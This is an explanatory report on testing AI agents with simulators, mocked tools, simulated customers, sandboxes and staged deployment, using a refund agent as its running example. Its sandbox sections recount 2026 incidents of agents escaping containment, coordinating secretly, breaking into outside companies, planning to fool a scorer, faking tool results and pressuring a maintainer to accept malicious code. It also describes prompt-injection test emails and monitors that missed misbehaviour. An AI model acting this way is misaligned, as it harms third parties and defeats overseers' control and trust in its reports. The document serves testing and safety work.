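Engineers compare a simulator's output with measurements of the real system to find out which parts of that system it represents faithfully. They usually begin by calibrating the simulator, adjusting its settings until its output matches some of those measurements, but a good match at this point can be misleading.

Suppose a car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it by 8 m/s every second. At a speed of *v*, its stopping distance in metres is

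*d* = 0.3 × *v* + *v*² / (2 × 8)

The simulator's designers forgot the delay, so their formula is *d* = *v*² / (2 × *a*). They measure one real stop from 10 m/s and find that *a* = 5.4 gives the right distance. They then try two other speeds:

| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 2.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 9.3 m | 9.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 31.0 m | 37.0 m |

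The simulated car stops too soon at low speed, which could produce false passes, and too late at high speed, which could produce false failures. Engineers therefore need to keep some measurements out of the calibration and use them only to check the result.

The Munich team ran this kind of check by sending identical commands to the real car and its simulated twin. In left turns, the real car followed a circle with an average radius of 1.79 m, and the twin's circle was 0.81 m too tight. In right turns, the error was only 0.16 m. The team suspects that the twin's calibration relied on right turns.

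This large error had little effect on the harder course. When the modular system had exact obstacle positions, it completed every run in both settings and followed similar paths. In a closed loop, the controller can compensate for a car that turns more sharply than expected. Engineers therefore need to compare complete runs as well as individual parts, as in back-to-back testing.

They also need to compare the simulator's likely error with the margin by which a system passes. If a simulated bus stops 0.7 m short of an obstacle, but simulated stopping distances can be wrong by 1 m, the real bus might hit it. Repeating the simulation many times would reduce random variation but not correct a faulty model of the brakes. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating such close results as unresolved and using them to choose the next physical tests.

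According to the survey, UN guidelines also recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of a simulator outside the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, checks manufacturers' simulations against physical tests but lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in specified procedures. Results based on that assumption can support claims about braking or steering but not a claim that the sensors will detect a pedestrian, and perception is where the modular system failed in Munich.

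A comparison between simulated and physical tests can also go out of date. If engineers retrain the driving software, replace a sensor model or modify the car, a simulation error that used to be harmless may start to change test results. Repeating every comparison after every update would cancel much of the saving from simulation. The survey proposes experiments in which researchers make deliberate changes, repeat either all the comparisons or only those that seem relevant, and count the wrong results that the shorter method misses.

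## What can mocked and simulated tools show about an agent?

The refund agent also needs a simulator, because its developers don't want an unfinished agent to pay out real money. They first give it mocked tools, which means the software around the model sends each call to a stand-in that replies without any real effect. If the stand-in has the same name, description and reply format as the real tool, the model receives the same kind of text as it would in real use.

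Testing an agent with mocked or simulated tools is closest to SIL, because the agent's own software is real. MIL has a weaker counterpart, since developers seldom build a separate model of an agent. They may first try out its instructions on a cheaper language model, but that model may follow them quite differently, so its results are weak evidence about the finished agent.

Even crude mocked tools show what a model does, which can differ from what it writes in a conversation. In *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one model passed harmful tasks to a second model that had simulated tools. When GPT-5 was the second model, it complied fully in 49% of the tasks but made a harmful tool call in only 35%. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to isolate the effect of having tools by running the same prompts and policies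 with and without a tool that transfers money. Any systematic difference then comes from the tool.

### One refund with three kinds of mocked tool

Suppose Ana Ruiz writes that a $60 kettle from order 1042 arrived broken. The agent should look up the order, refund $60 and send a reply. The testers also hide an instruction in her email telling the agent to refund five other orders.

The simplest mocked tool gives a fixed reply. Every order look-up returns "kettle, $60, paid, not refunded", and every refund request returns "refund issued". A developer can write these replies in minutes. The log shows whether the agent looked up the order before requesting a refund, whether it used the right order number and amount, and whether it tried to refund the other five orders.

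But this is an open-loop test, so a request to refund $600 also returns "refund issued". If the agent sensibly searches by email address instead of order number, the script may have no reply. The testers then have to add one, or they will fail an agent that did nothing wrong.

A programmed tool closes the loop by keeping records that change. When the agent requests a refund, a short program goes through these steps:

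1. It finds the order, or returns an error if there isn't one.
2. It subtracts earlier refunds from the price and returns an error if the request exceeds what is left.
3. It returns an error if the amount is over the $100 limit.
4. It records the refund and returns a confirmation.

Testers can now inject faults, as engineers do on a HIL rig. For example, the program could record Ana's refund but return "request timed out". A careful agent looks up the order again, sees the refund and stops, while a careless one sends the request again. The program rejects the second request because nothing is left to refund, but the real payment service might accept it. Testers therefore need to count attempted refunds as well as completed ones, or the program's rejection will hide the agent's mistake.

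The third option is to have another language model write the replies. It receives the tools' descriptions and the calls so far, with an instruction to answer as the real tools would. The testers don't have to program anything, and the model can answer requests they didn't foresee. If the agent asks for the courier's delivery notes, the model might invent a note saying that the shop has already sent Ana a new kettle. The testers then learn how the agent handles a complication they hadn't thought of. But the model may also confirm a refund and then write its next reply as if the refund had never happened.

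| | Fixed replies | Programmed tools | AI-written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up after the refund | "Not refunded" | "Refunded $60" | Probably "refunded $60" |
| Request to refund $600 | "Refund issued" | An error | Probably an error |
| A request nobody foresaw | No useful reply | An error | A plausible invention |
| Faults it is best at revealing | Wrong order, amount or sequence of calls | Repeated refunds and poor recovery from errors | Poor handling of surprises |

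### ToolEmu and AI-written replies

ToolEmu, a framework from 2023, pioneered the use of AI-written tool replies in safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 36 toolkits, with 144 test cases. The approach was attractive because it was fast. Testers needed about 15 minutes for a case, compared with about 8 hours to build a real sandbox.

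The cases involve harmless instructions that leave out something important. One of the toolkits imitates a bank and another the payment app Venmo. ToolEmu also has an adversarial mode, in which the simulating model receives a description of what could go wrong and creates a situation where it is likely to happen. For the refund agent, the simulating model might invent a second customer called Ana Ruiz.

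Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found to be realistic. A developer who investigates 100 such failures would therefore waste time on about 31. This may be acceptable when each test takes so little effort to run. But the figure doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed, which matters for a gate because missed failures can let an unsafe agent through to the next stage. The reviewers also judged only whether a failure was plausible, which is weaker evidence than reproducing it with real tools.

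Researchers still used ToolEmu in 2025, for example to compare two versions of an agent. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to stop whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2.

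A rough simulator is well suited to comparisons of this kind, because many of its errors affect both versions. Still, it is surprising that Claude 4 Sonnet stopped in 72% of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly abandoned tasks they would have handled badly. The language model used for scoring may also have scored agents that stopped too highly.

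### How accurate are simulated tools?

A language model can imitate a tool's replies much better than it can keep track of the tool's records. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. They gave each model the stored data, the agent's request and the tool's own code. The model had to write the reply and list every change to the data. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results:

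| Changes the call should make | Calls for which the model got the data exactly right |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| One | 36–72%, depending on the model |
| Five | 4% at most |

The models were right on 10–23% of all calls that should have changed something. A refund can easily change five things: the order's status, the amount refunded, the shop's balance, the list of refunds and the time of the last update.

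Testers might not notice the errors. On calls that should have made at least three changes, four of the seven models still wrote the correct reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. So a simulated refund tool could confirm Ana's refund without recording it, and if the agent paid the refund again, the testers would blame the agent.

Models also invented rules. In one case the tool's code accepted three wildlife sightings recorded more than 11 days apart, but a model rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other.

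The test was strict in requiring an exact match, because some values, such as the time the code ran, are impossible to predict. But even if every failure involving such a value counted as a success, GPT-5.4 would have been right in only about 42% of the calls with three or more changes. Letting the models reason before answering helped most of them very little. Newer models may do better, but an easier solution is to have ordinary code keep the order records and use a language model only to write the free text, such as complaints and delivery notes.

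*SynthTools* (2025) reports a more favourable figure, with 86% of AI-written replies correct. A second language model marked the replies, and its marks were right in 97% of the cases where the researchers knew the answer. The two results are compatible because *SynthTools* checked only the replies, whereas Liu and colleagues also checked the data behind them. Testers can rely on AI-written replies more when they only need a plausible answer to a single look-up than when they need the replies to stay consistent over ten calls.

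Programmed tools keep consistent records, but their rules may differ from those of the real service. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured this for Lark, a suite of workplace apps. They built two imitations of its 14 tools. A language model wrote one of them from the documentation alone. For the other, the team first sent the live service many valid and deliberately invalid requests, and the model wrote code that reproduced the recorded answers. The researchers then compared both imitations with 50 records of real calls, starting each from the same data as the real service:

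| How they built the imitation | Valid calls wrongly rejected | Invalid calls wrongly accepted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
| By probing the live service | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

A mocked tool that rejects valid calls produces false failures, while one that accepts invalid calls can produce false passes. Many developers write mocked tools from documentation, and such tools often make both errors. The experiment covered only one service and 50 calls, so 94% is a rough figure. It also checked calls one at a time, so it didn't measure how an early error could affect the rest of a task.

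Li and colleagues report consistently more unsafe behaviour in more realistic test environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. The environments also contain different tasks, so realism may not be the only cause. The result is still a reason to be cautious about an agent that showed no unsafe behaviour with mocked tools.

### Simulated customers

The refund agent also needs a customer to talk to, and in most tests of this kind another language model plays that role. The second model receives a short brief, such as "your kettle arrived broken and you want your money back", and writes the customer's messages until the conversation ends.

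In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that few researchers had compared simulated users directly with people. Two larger comparisons followed in early 2026. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a company's policies while changing bookings or orders in a mock database.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in 165 tasks with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent's success rate with some of them reached 77.8%. A shop with a 70% pass mark might approve this agent after testing it with simulated customers but reject it after testing it with people.

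The simulated customers were too helpful and tended to give all the details at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. For the refund agent, the difference in detail matters most. If the simulated Ana always gives her order number, the testers won't find out whether the agent would otherwise ask for it or pick the first Ana Ruiz in the database.

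Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the simulator instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Four models trained by other researchers to imitate people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models did not follow their briefs well.

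The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet simulated the customer and 75.9% when a later version did. τ-bench scores from two companies may therefore not be comparable if the companies used different simulated customers.

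The team also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with success rates that differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the standard English speakers. An average over simulated customers could therefore hide that an agent serves some real customers much worse than others.

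Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, but part of this pattern could be due to chance. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all five, so some tasks in this class were probably easier than they looked.

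The causes of failure also differed, which is a more useful result for developers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations but only about a quarter of the human ones. Human customers more often caused the failure, by misunderstanding or omitting something. Some of these mistakes may come from role-playing, since a real customer does not have to remember a brief. But real customers also make mistakes, and an agent has to cope with them.

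Simulated customers are still useful for running thousands of conversations cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend that people then repeat a smaller set, with easy and hard tasks from each area, to check whether the main conclusions hold. Engineers similarly use simulation to choose which tests to repeat on a track.

### Deciding whether the agent passed

With mocked tools, testers can see every call and every record, so they can score a run in several ways.

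One method is to compare the final records with the correct ones. After Ana's case, the database should contain one new refund of $60 for order 1042 and no other change. τ-bench does this and also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it may fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. It may also pass an agent that revealed another customer's address, because doing so doesn't change the database.

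Zhou and colleagues found that people often disagreed with these scores. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people considered 71% successful. Of those it marked as successes, people considered 33% failed or only partly successful. People aren't always right, since customers can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy. A shop needs both measures because they assess different things.

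An agent can also cause harm that doesn't show in the final records. If it pays a stranger and then reverses the payment, the records may end up correct. Testers therefore list forbidden actions, such as refunding an order that the customer didn't mention, and check every tool call against the list. This check misses any harmful action that nobody thought to list.

Testers often use a language model to judge things that are harder to define, such as whether a reply was misleading. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), for example, has a model assess whether the agent made the right calls, passed information correctly between tools and based its answer on what the tools returned. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 91.5% of 970 intermediate steps, but was sometimes too strict with agents that reached the right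 result with a different tool. Li and colleagues list other biases, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own output.

An AI judge can agree with people on most steps and still miss an important type of error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) showed this with a form of fault injection, running the same tasks with and without a wrong but correctly formatted value in the agent's first tool call. A program that checked the calls, the resulting records and the final answer found that the error rate rose by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. A group of AI judges put the increase at only 2.5 points. A refund to the wrong order number is this type of error, so the shop should use code to check order numbers, amounts and accounts, and use an AI judge only for what code cannot check.

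Gurram also found that agents reported the results of tool calls they had never made, in up to 42.5% of runs for the worst model. The main cause was the software around the model, which let the model request an action and give its final answer in the same message, before the tool had replied. Mocked tools are enough to find this problem, and developers could reduce it without changing the model.

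### Physics, software and people

A vehicle simulator is based on physics, so engineers who have measured a car's brakes can calculate its stopping distance at speeds they have not tried. No comparable law predicts how a payment service will behave. Its programmers may have decided that refunds more than 90 days after purchase need a different form of request, and testing a thousand refunds at 30 days would not reveal that rule.

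Mocked tools also make a different kind of error than simulated cars do. If a simulated car stops only just in time, engineers can distrust the result, but a refund request has no such margin because the service either accepts or rejects it. When a mocked tool agrees with the real one on 94% of calls, it gives the opposite answer on the other 6%, and the testers don't know which calls those are.

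But engineers can often copy software exactly, whereas a vehicle simulator can only approximate a wet road. If the shop runs its own order database, it can install the same version with the same settings on a test computer. The copy will apply every rule, including those that nobody at the shop remembers. It may still behave differently if its customer records are tidier than the real ones or if fewer people use it at once.

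The shop can't copy the payment service because another company owns the code. It can probe the service and imitate its responses, but the imitation, unlike a simulation of the physics of braking, may go out of date overnight if the company changes a rule. The shop therefore needs to regularly resend a sample of harmless requests to the real service and compare the responses with its mocked tool's.

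Customers are the hardest part of the plant to simulate, because the shop has no code or formula that predicts what they will write. Tests with mocked tools can therefore provide good evidence that the agent won't refund an order twice, at least where the order records are an exact copy, but much weaker evidence that it will work out which of the customers named Ana Ruiz has written to it.

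## What does a sandbox with real software add, and does it contain the agent?

A shop that can install an exact copy of its order database can also install exact copies of the other software it controls. Together these form a sandbox, the nearest counterpart of a HIL rig. The agent works with real programs, files and interfaces in an isolated environment, and the developers simulate or block everything outside it.

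For the refund agent, the shop could install its order database, filled with invented customers, and a mail server that delivers only within the sandbox. Many payment companies offer a test mode that accepts refund requests without moving money, so the shop can connect the agent to that instead of the live service.

### Building the boundary

A sandbox usually has several layers, each of which can fail:

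| Layer | What it does for the refund agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Separates the agent's programs from the shop's other computers | A software flaw gives the agent a way into the host computer |
| Network rules | Allow traffic to the test database and mail server, and block the rest | A permitted server passes traffic on to the internet |
| Test credentials | Log the agent in to accounts with no real money or data | Someone copies in a real password |
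| Snapshots | Restore the same records before every run | Files stored outside the snapshot survive from one run to the next |
| Logs | Record commands, tool calls and network traffic | The agent gains access to the logging software and alters the record |

A container separates a group of programs from others on the same computer, but all the programs share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which usually makes it harder to escape from. Developers can also run containers inside a virtual machine, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did for SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests of whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from real infrastructure.

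### Faults that real software exposes

Like a HIL rig, a sandbox can reveal timing faults that earlier stages hide. The programmed refund tool recorded each refund at once, but the shop's real database might not record a refund until the payment service confirms it, say four seconds later. Suppose Ana Ruiz complains twice about her $60 kettle, and two copies of the agent each handle one email. The first requests a refund. One second later, the other looks up the order, sees no refund and requests one too. If Ana's payment also covered a $90 toaster, the payment service may accept both refunds because they total less than she paid.

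Real emails also contain more than plain text. Ana's order number might appear only in a photograph, or an email might include white text on a white background that the agent can read but staff can't see. With real access rights, the shop may also discover that the agent's database account can change orders when the agent only needs to read them.

A mocked tool handles only the kinds of calls its author anticipated, while on a real computer the agent can try any program it finds. If the refund tool keeps failing, an agent with a command line might edit the order record directly and report that it has paid Ana. A sandbox is the first stage where testers can see this happen.

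Parts of the plant are still simulated or missing. No bank checks a test refund for fraud, and no customer disputes it a month later. The accounts have no history. The customers are still simulated, with all the weaknesses that brings. The open internet is missing or reduced to stored copies, so the agent cannot open a courier's tracking page.

A sandbox can make an easy task impossible by blocking files the task needs. On 8 May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked access to them. The agent spent a long time looking for another way to reach the files, and tried to break through the server that supplied its software packages. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded in a similar attempt.

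### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents could, however, fetch packages from an internal server, which many runs shared. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the incident back to May:

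| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for one another on the package server and used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 June – 5 July | Gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. They took the server offline on 5 July, after it had stopped working |
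| 8–10 July | Started a new message board, reached the internet through a different flaw and found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face | OpenAI learned of this only after 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which cut off their access |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI's monitoring |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion with an AI system that looks for patterns in security alerts. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI later established that the agents had also downloaded four private code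 repositories.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eleven days after they first accessed the internet.

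OpenAI had a chance to prevent this in early July. It repaired the weaknesses it had found in the package server and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but the people in charge of incident response did not yet realise that agents were using the server to communicate. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

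OpenAI's report describes the agents as going to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They held back from using these codes because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

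The two reports also differ on the logs. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received, though only in small tests, and could not rule out having missed larger deceptions. Their investigation was also limited because they spent six days at OpenAI, the company set the scope, and they could not run the main model themselves.

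### The part that impossible tasks played

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Some of these tasks were probably impossible, because not every software weakness allows a working attack. But the figure doesn't isolate the effect of impossible tasks. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task has more time to do so. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that earlier runs had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both habits had become more common during training.

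OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, removed the package server from its research sandboxes and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the main model involved. Its plan now requires virtual machines for untrusted code, with two independent layers of network control. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly. OpenAI is regularly using its own models to attack its sandboxes and is building a way to shut down any test quickly.

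### A test rig with live power

A HIL rig with live power can injure someone, so engineers fit guards and an emergency stop that does not depend on the unit under test. Incidents at several organisations in 2026 suggest that a sandbox needs the same precautions, although developers used to think of it as the safe place to try a dangerous agent.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its security tests that day and had identified three break-ins by the next day. Its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two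 companies had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 independent runs would have about a 96% chance of showing no break-ins. These runs weren't independent, since four of the six break-ins happened in repeats of one exercise whose fictional company shared a name with a real one. Checking each exercise before it starts would therefore be more useful than repeating the same ones more often.

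Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models. In September, after finding a fourth case and scanning about 481 million transcripts, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. In a simulated repeat of the worst case, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

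Other developers had similar trouble. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, which the model used to exploit a weakness in an outside service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test Irregular ran in May. The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was closer to OpenAI's. The research firm Frontier Security reported that the model got past a sandbox developed by the UK institute and reached information outside it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers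 Say*.

The UK institute also had an incident, but the agents did not have to escape to reach the internet because the testers had deliberately given them access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

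Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so making every task solvable would not have prevented all the misbehavior.

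### Stronger boundaries and their limits

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to follow a longer procedure:

1. Cut off the internet by default, and keep the keys to the model's own service outside the sandbox.
2. Check the configuration before every test.
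3. Have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
4. Confirm that each task has a solution.
5. State which systems and actions are off limits, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone leaves a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
6. Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it goes out of scope.

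Anthropic reviewed recent tests inside its own sandbox software and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden systems, but it did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes. Good sandboxes therefore seem to contain current agents most of the time. However, researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent further incidents as agents become more capable.

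Monitoring can fail too. New monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify the model's targets as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The shop should likewise have a program outside the sandbox that cuts the connection whenever the agent contacts an unlisted address, regardless of the agent's explanation.

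METR has documented 44 cases in which agents broke out of test environments, acted against their users' intentions or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Aviation has long had independent accident investigators, and the disagreements between OpenAI's report and the outside report are a good argument for having them in AI too.

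### Testing something other than the product

The models in these security tests ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so in aviation terms the test article did not conform to the design. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, and it never intended to release the main model.

Developers test this way to learn what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards, because a model that refuses every task reveals little about its abilities. But such a test can't show how often the released product would misbehave. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex, cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Anthropic found that the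 filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three break-ins the company had studied in depth, and that the reviewer in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

These results are encouraging, but the companies obtained them on incidents they already knew about. A hundredfold reduction may also leave a lot of risk. If an agent attacked something in 10% of unprotected runs, it would still do so in one protected run in 1,000, or 20 runs in 20,000.

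A shop might remove the $100 limit in its sandbox to find out whether the agent would try to refund $5,000. The shop also has to test the agent with the limit in place, using the same model version, instructions and access rights as in the planned release. It should record the two sets of results separately. Otherwise it could hold back a safe product because the agent failed without the limit, or release an agent with many tools because it passed in a sandbox with few.

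### Is a research test exempt from the law?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

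*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's main model was never for sale, which supports applying the exemption, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already a commercial product in a more restricted form. The tests also reached the real world unintentionally, so it is unclear whether they count as real-world testing.

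Under a broad exemption, the AI Act would barely regulate the most capable models for as long as their developers kept them in the laboratory. Aviation law applies even before a product goes on sale. A prototype aircraft needs the FAA's permission before its first flight because it could fall on someone uninvolved in the test.

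## How can an agent be tried on real work before it acts alone?

The refund agent's sandbox has invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. From there the shop can let in real work gradually, by changing what the agent sees, what it may do and who checks it:

| Step | What is real | Who bears the harm | What the shop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past emails and records | Customers whose data could leak | How often the agent decides as staff did |
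| Read-only access | Live records and access rights | Customers whose data could leak | How often a look-up reaches the right record |
| Shadow deployment | Live emails and records | Customers whose data could leak | Agreement with staff on live cases |
| Approval of each action | Everything, but a person can refuse | Customers and the shop, if the person misses an error | Proposals rejected, and known errors caught |
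| Canary release | Everything, for a small share of the work | Mostly the customers in that share | Wrong refunds and complaints per 1,000 cases |
| Sampling afterwards | Everything | Any customer | Errors in a random sample |

### Replay and read-only access

In a replay, the shop gives the agent cases that staff have already closed and compares its decisions with theirs. Real emails have the missing order numbers and forwarded threads that simulated customers tend to leave out. (Some developers also rebuild tests from real conversations so that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests.)

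The shop has to restore its records to how they were when each email arrived. If the database already lists order 1042 as "refunded $60", the agent can read the answer. Staff also make mistakes, so the agent isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them. A third person can judge the two decisions without knowing which one came from the agent.

With read-only access, the agent can look things up in the live order database but not change them. The shop may discover that the agent's account can open more records than anyone intended, or that the agent picks the wrong Ana Ruiz from among thousands of real customers. The agent can still do harm, because a hidden instruction in an email could lead it to copy an address into a web request. The shop must therefore block every route the agent could use to send data out.

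### Shadow deployment and the missing next email

In a shadow deployment, the agent receives each email as it arrives and proposes an action, while a member of staff handles the case. The shop records the proposal but doesn't carry it out. Staff don't see the proposal, so it can't influence their decisions. If a criminal sends an email with hidden instructions, the shop can see, without losing any money, whether the agent follows them.

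When an agent proposes actions but staff decide what to do, the trial can't show how customers would have responded to proposals that staff didn't follow. Suppose Ana writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent proposes asking for a photograph, but a member of staff refunds her $60 straight away. Ana replies, "Thanks! Do I need to send the kettle back?" Her reply doesn't show whether she would have sent the photograph, ignored the request or lost her temper.

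The shop could leave the agent's request for a photograph in the agent's history, but then Ana's reply would make no sense. If the shop instead replaces the request with the staff member's message, the agent starts every turn from a situation that a competent person created, and the shop never learns how the agent handles the results of its own decisions.

The same thing happens with tools. An agent that proposes a refund expects a confirmation before it continues, but nobody has sent the refund, so the shop has to fake the confirmation. A shadow deployment therefore uses a mocked tool for any action that changes something.

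The problem grows with the length of the task. If the agent agrees with staff on a share *a* of decisions, and disagreements are independent, the chance that it reaches decision number *n* without an earlier disagreement is

*a*ⁿ⁻¹

| Decisions in the case | Still on the agent's own path at the last one, with 90% agreement | With 98% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 66% | 92% |
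| 10 | 39% | 83% |
| 20 | 14% | 68% |

The shop can't solve this by counting only the cases without a disagreement. Those are probably the easy ones, so the result would overstate how well the agent performs.

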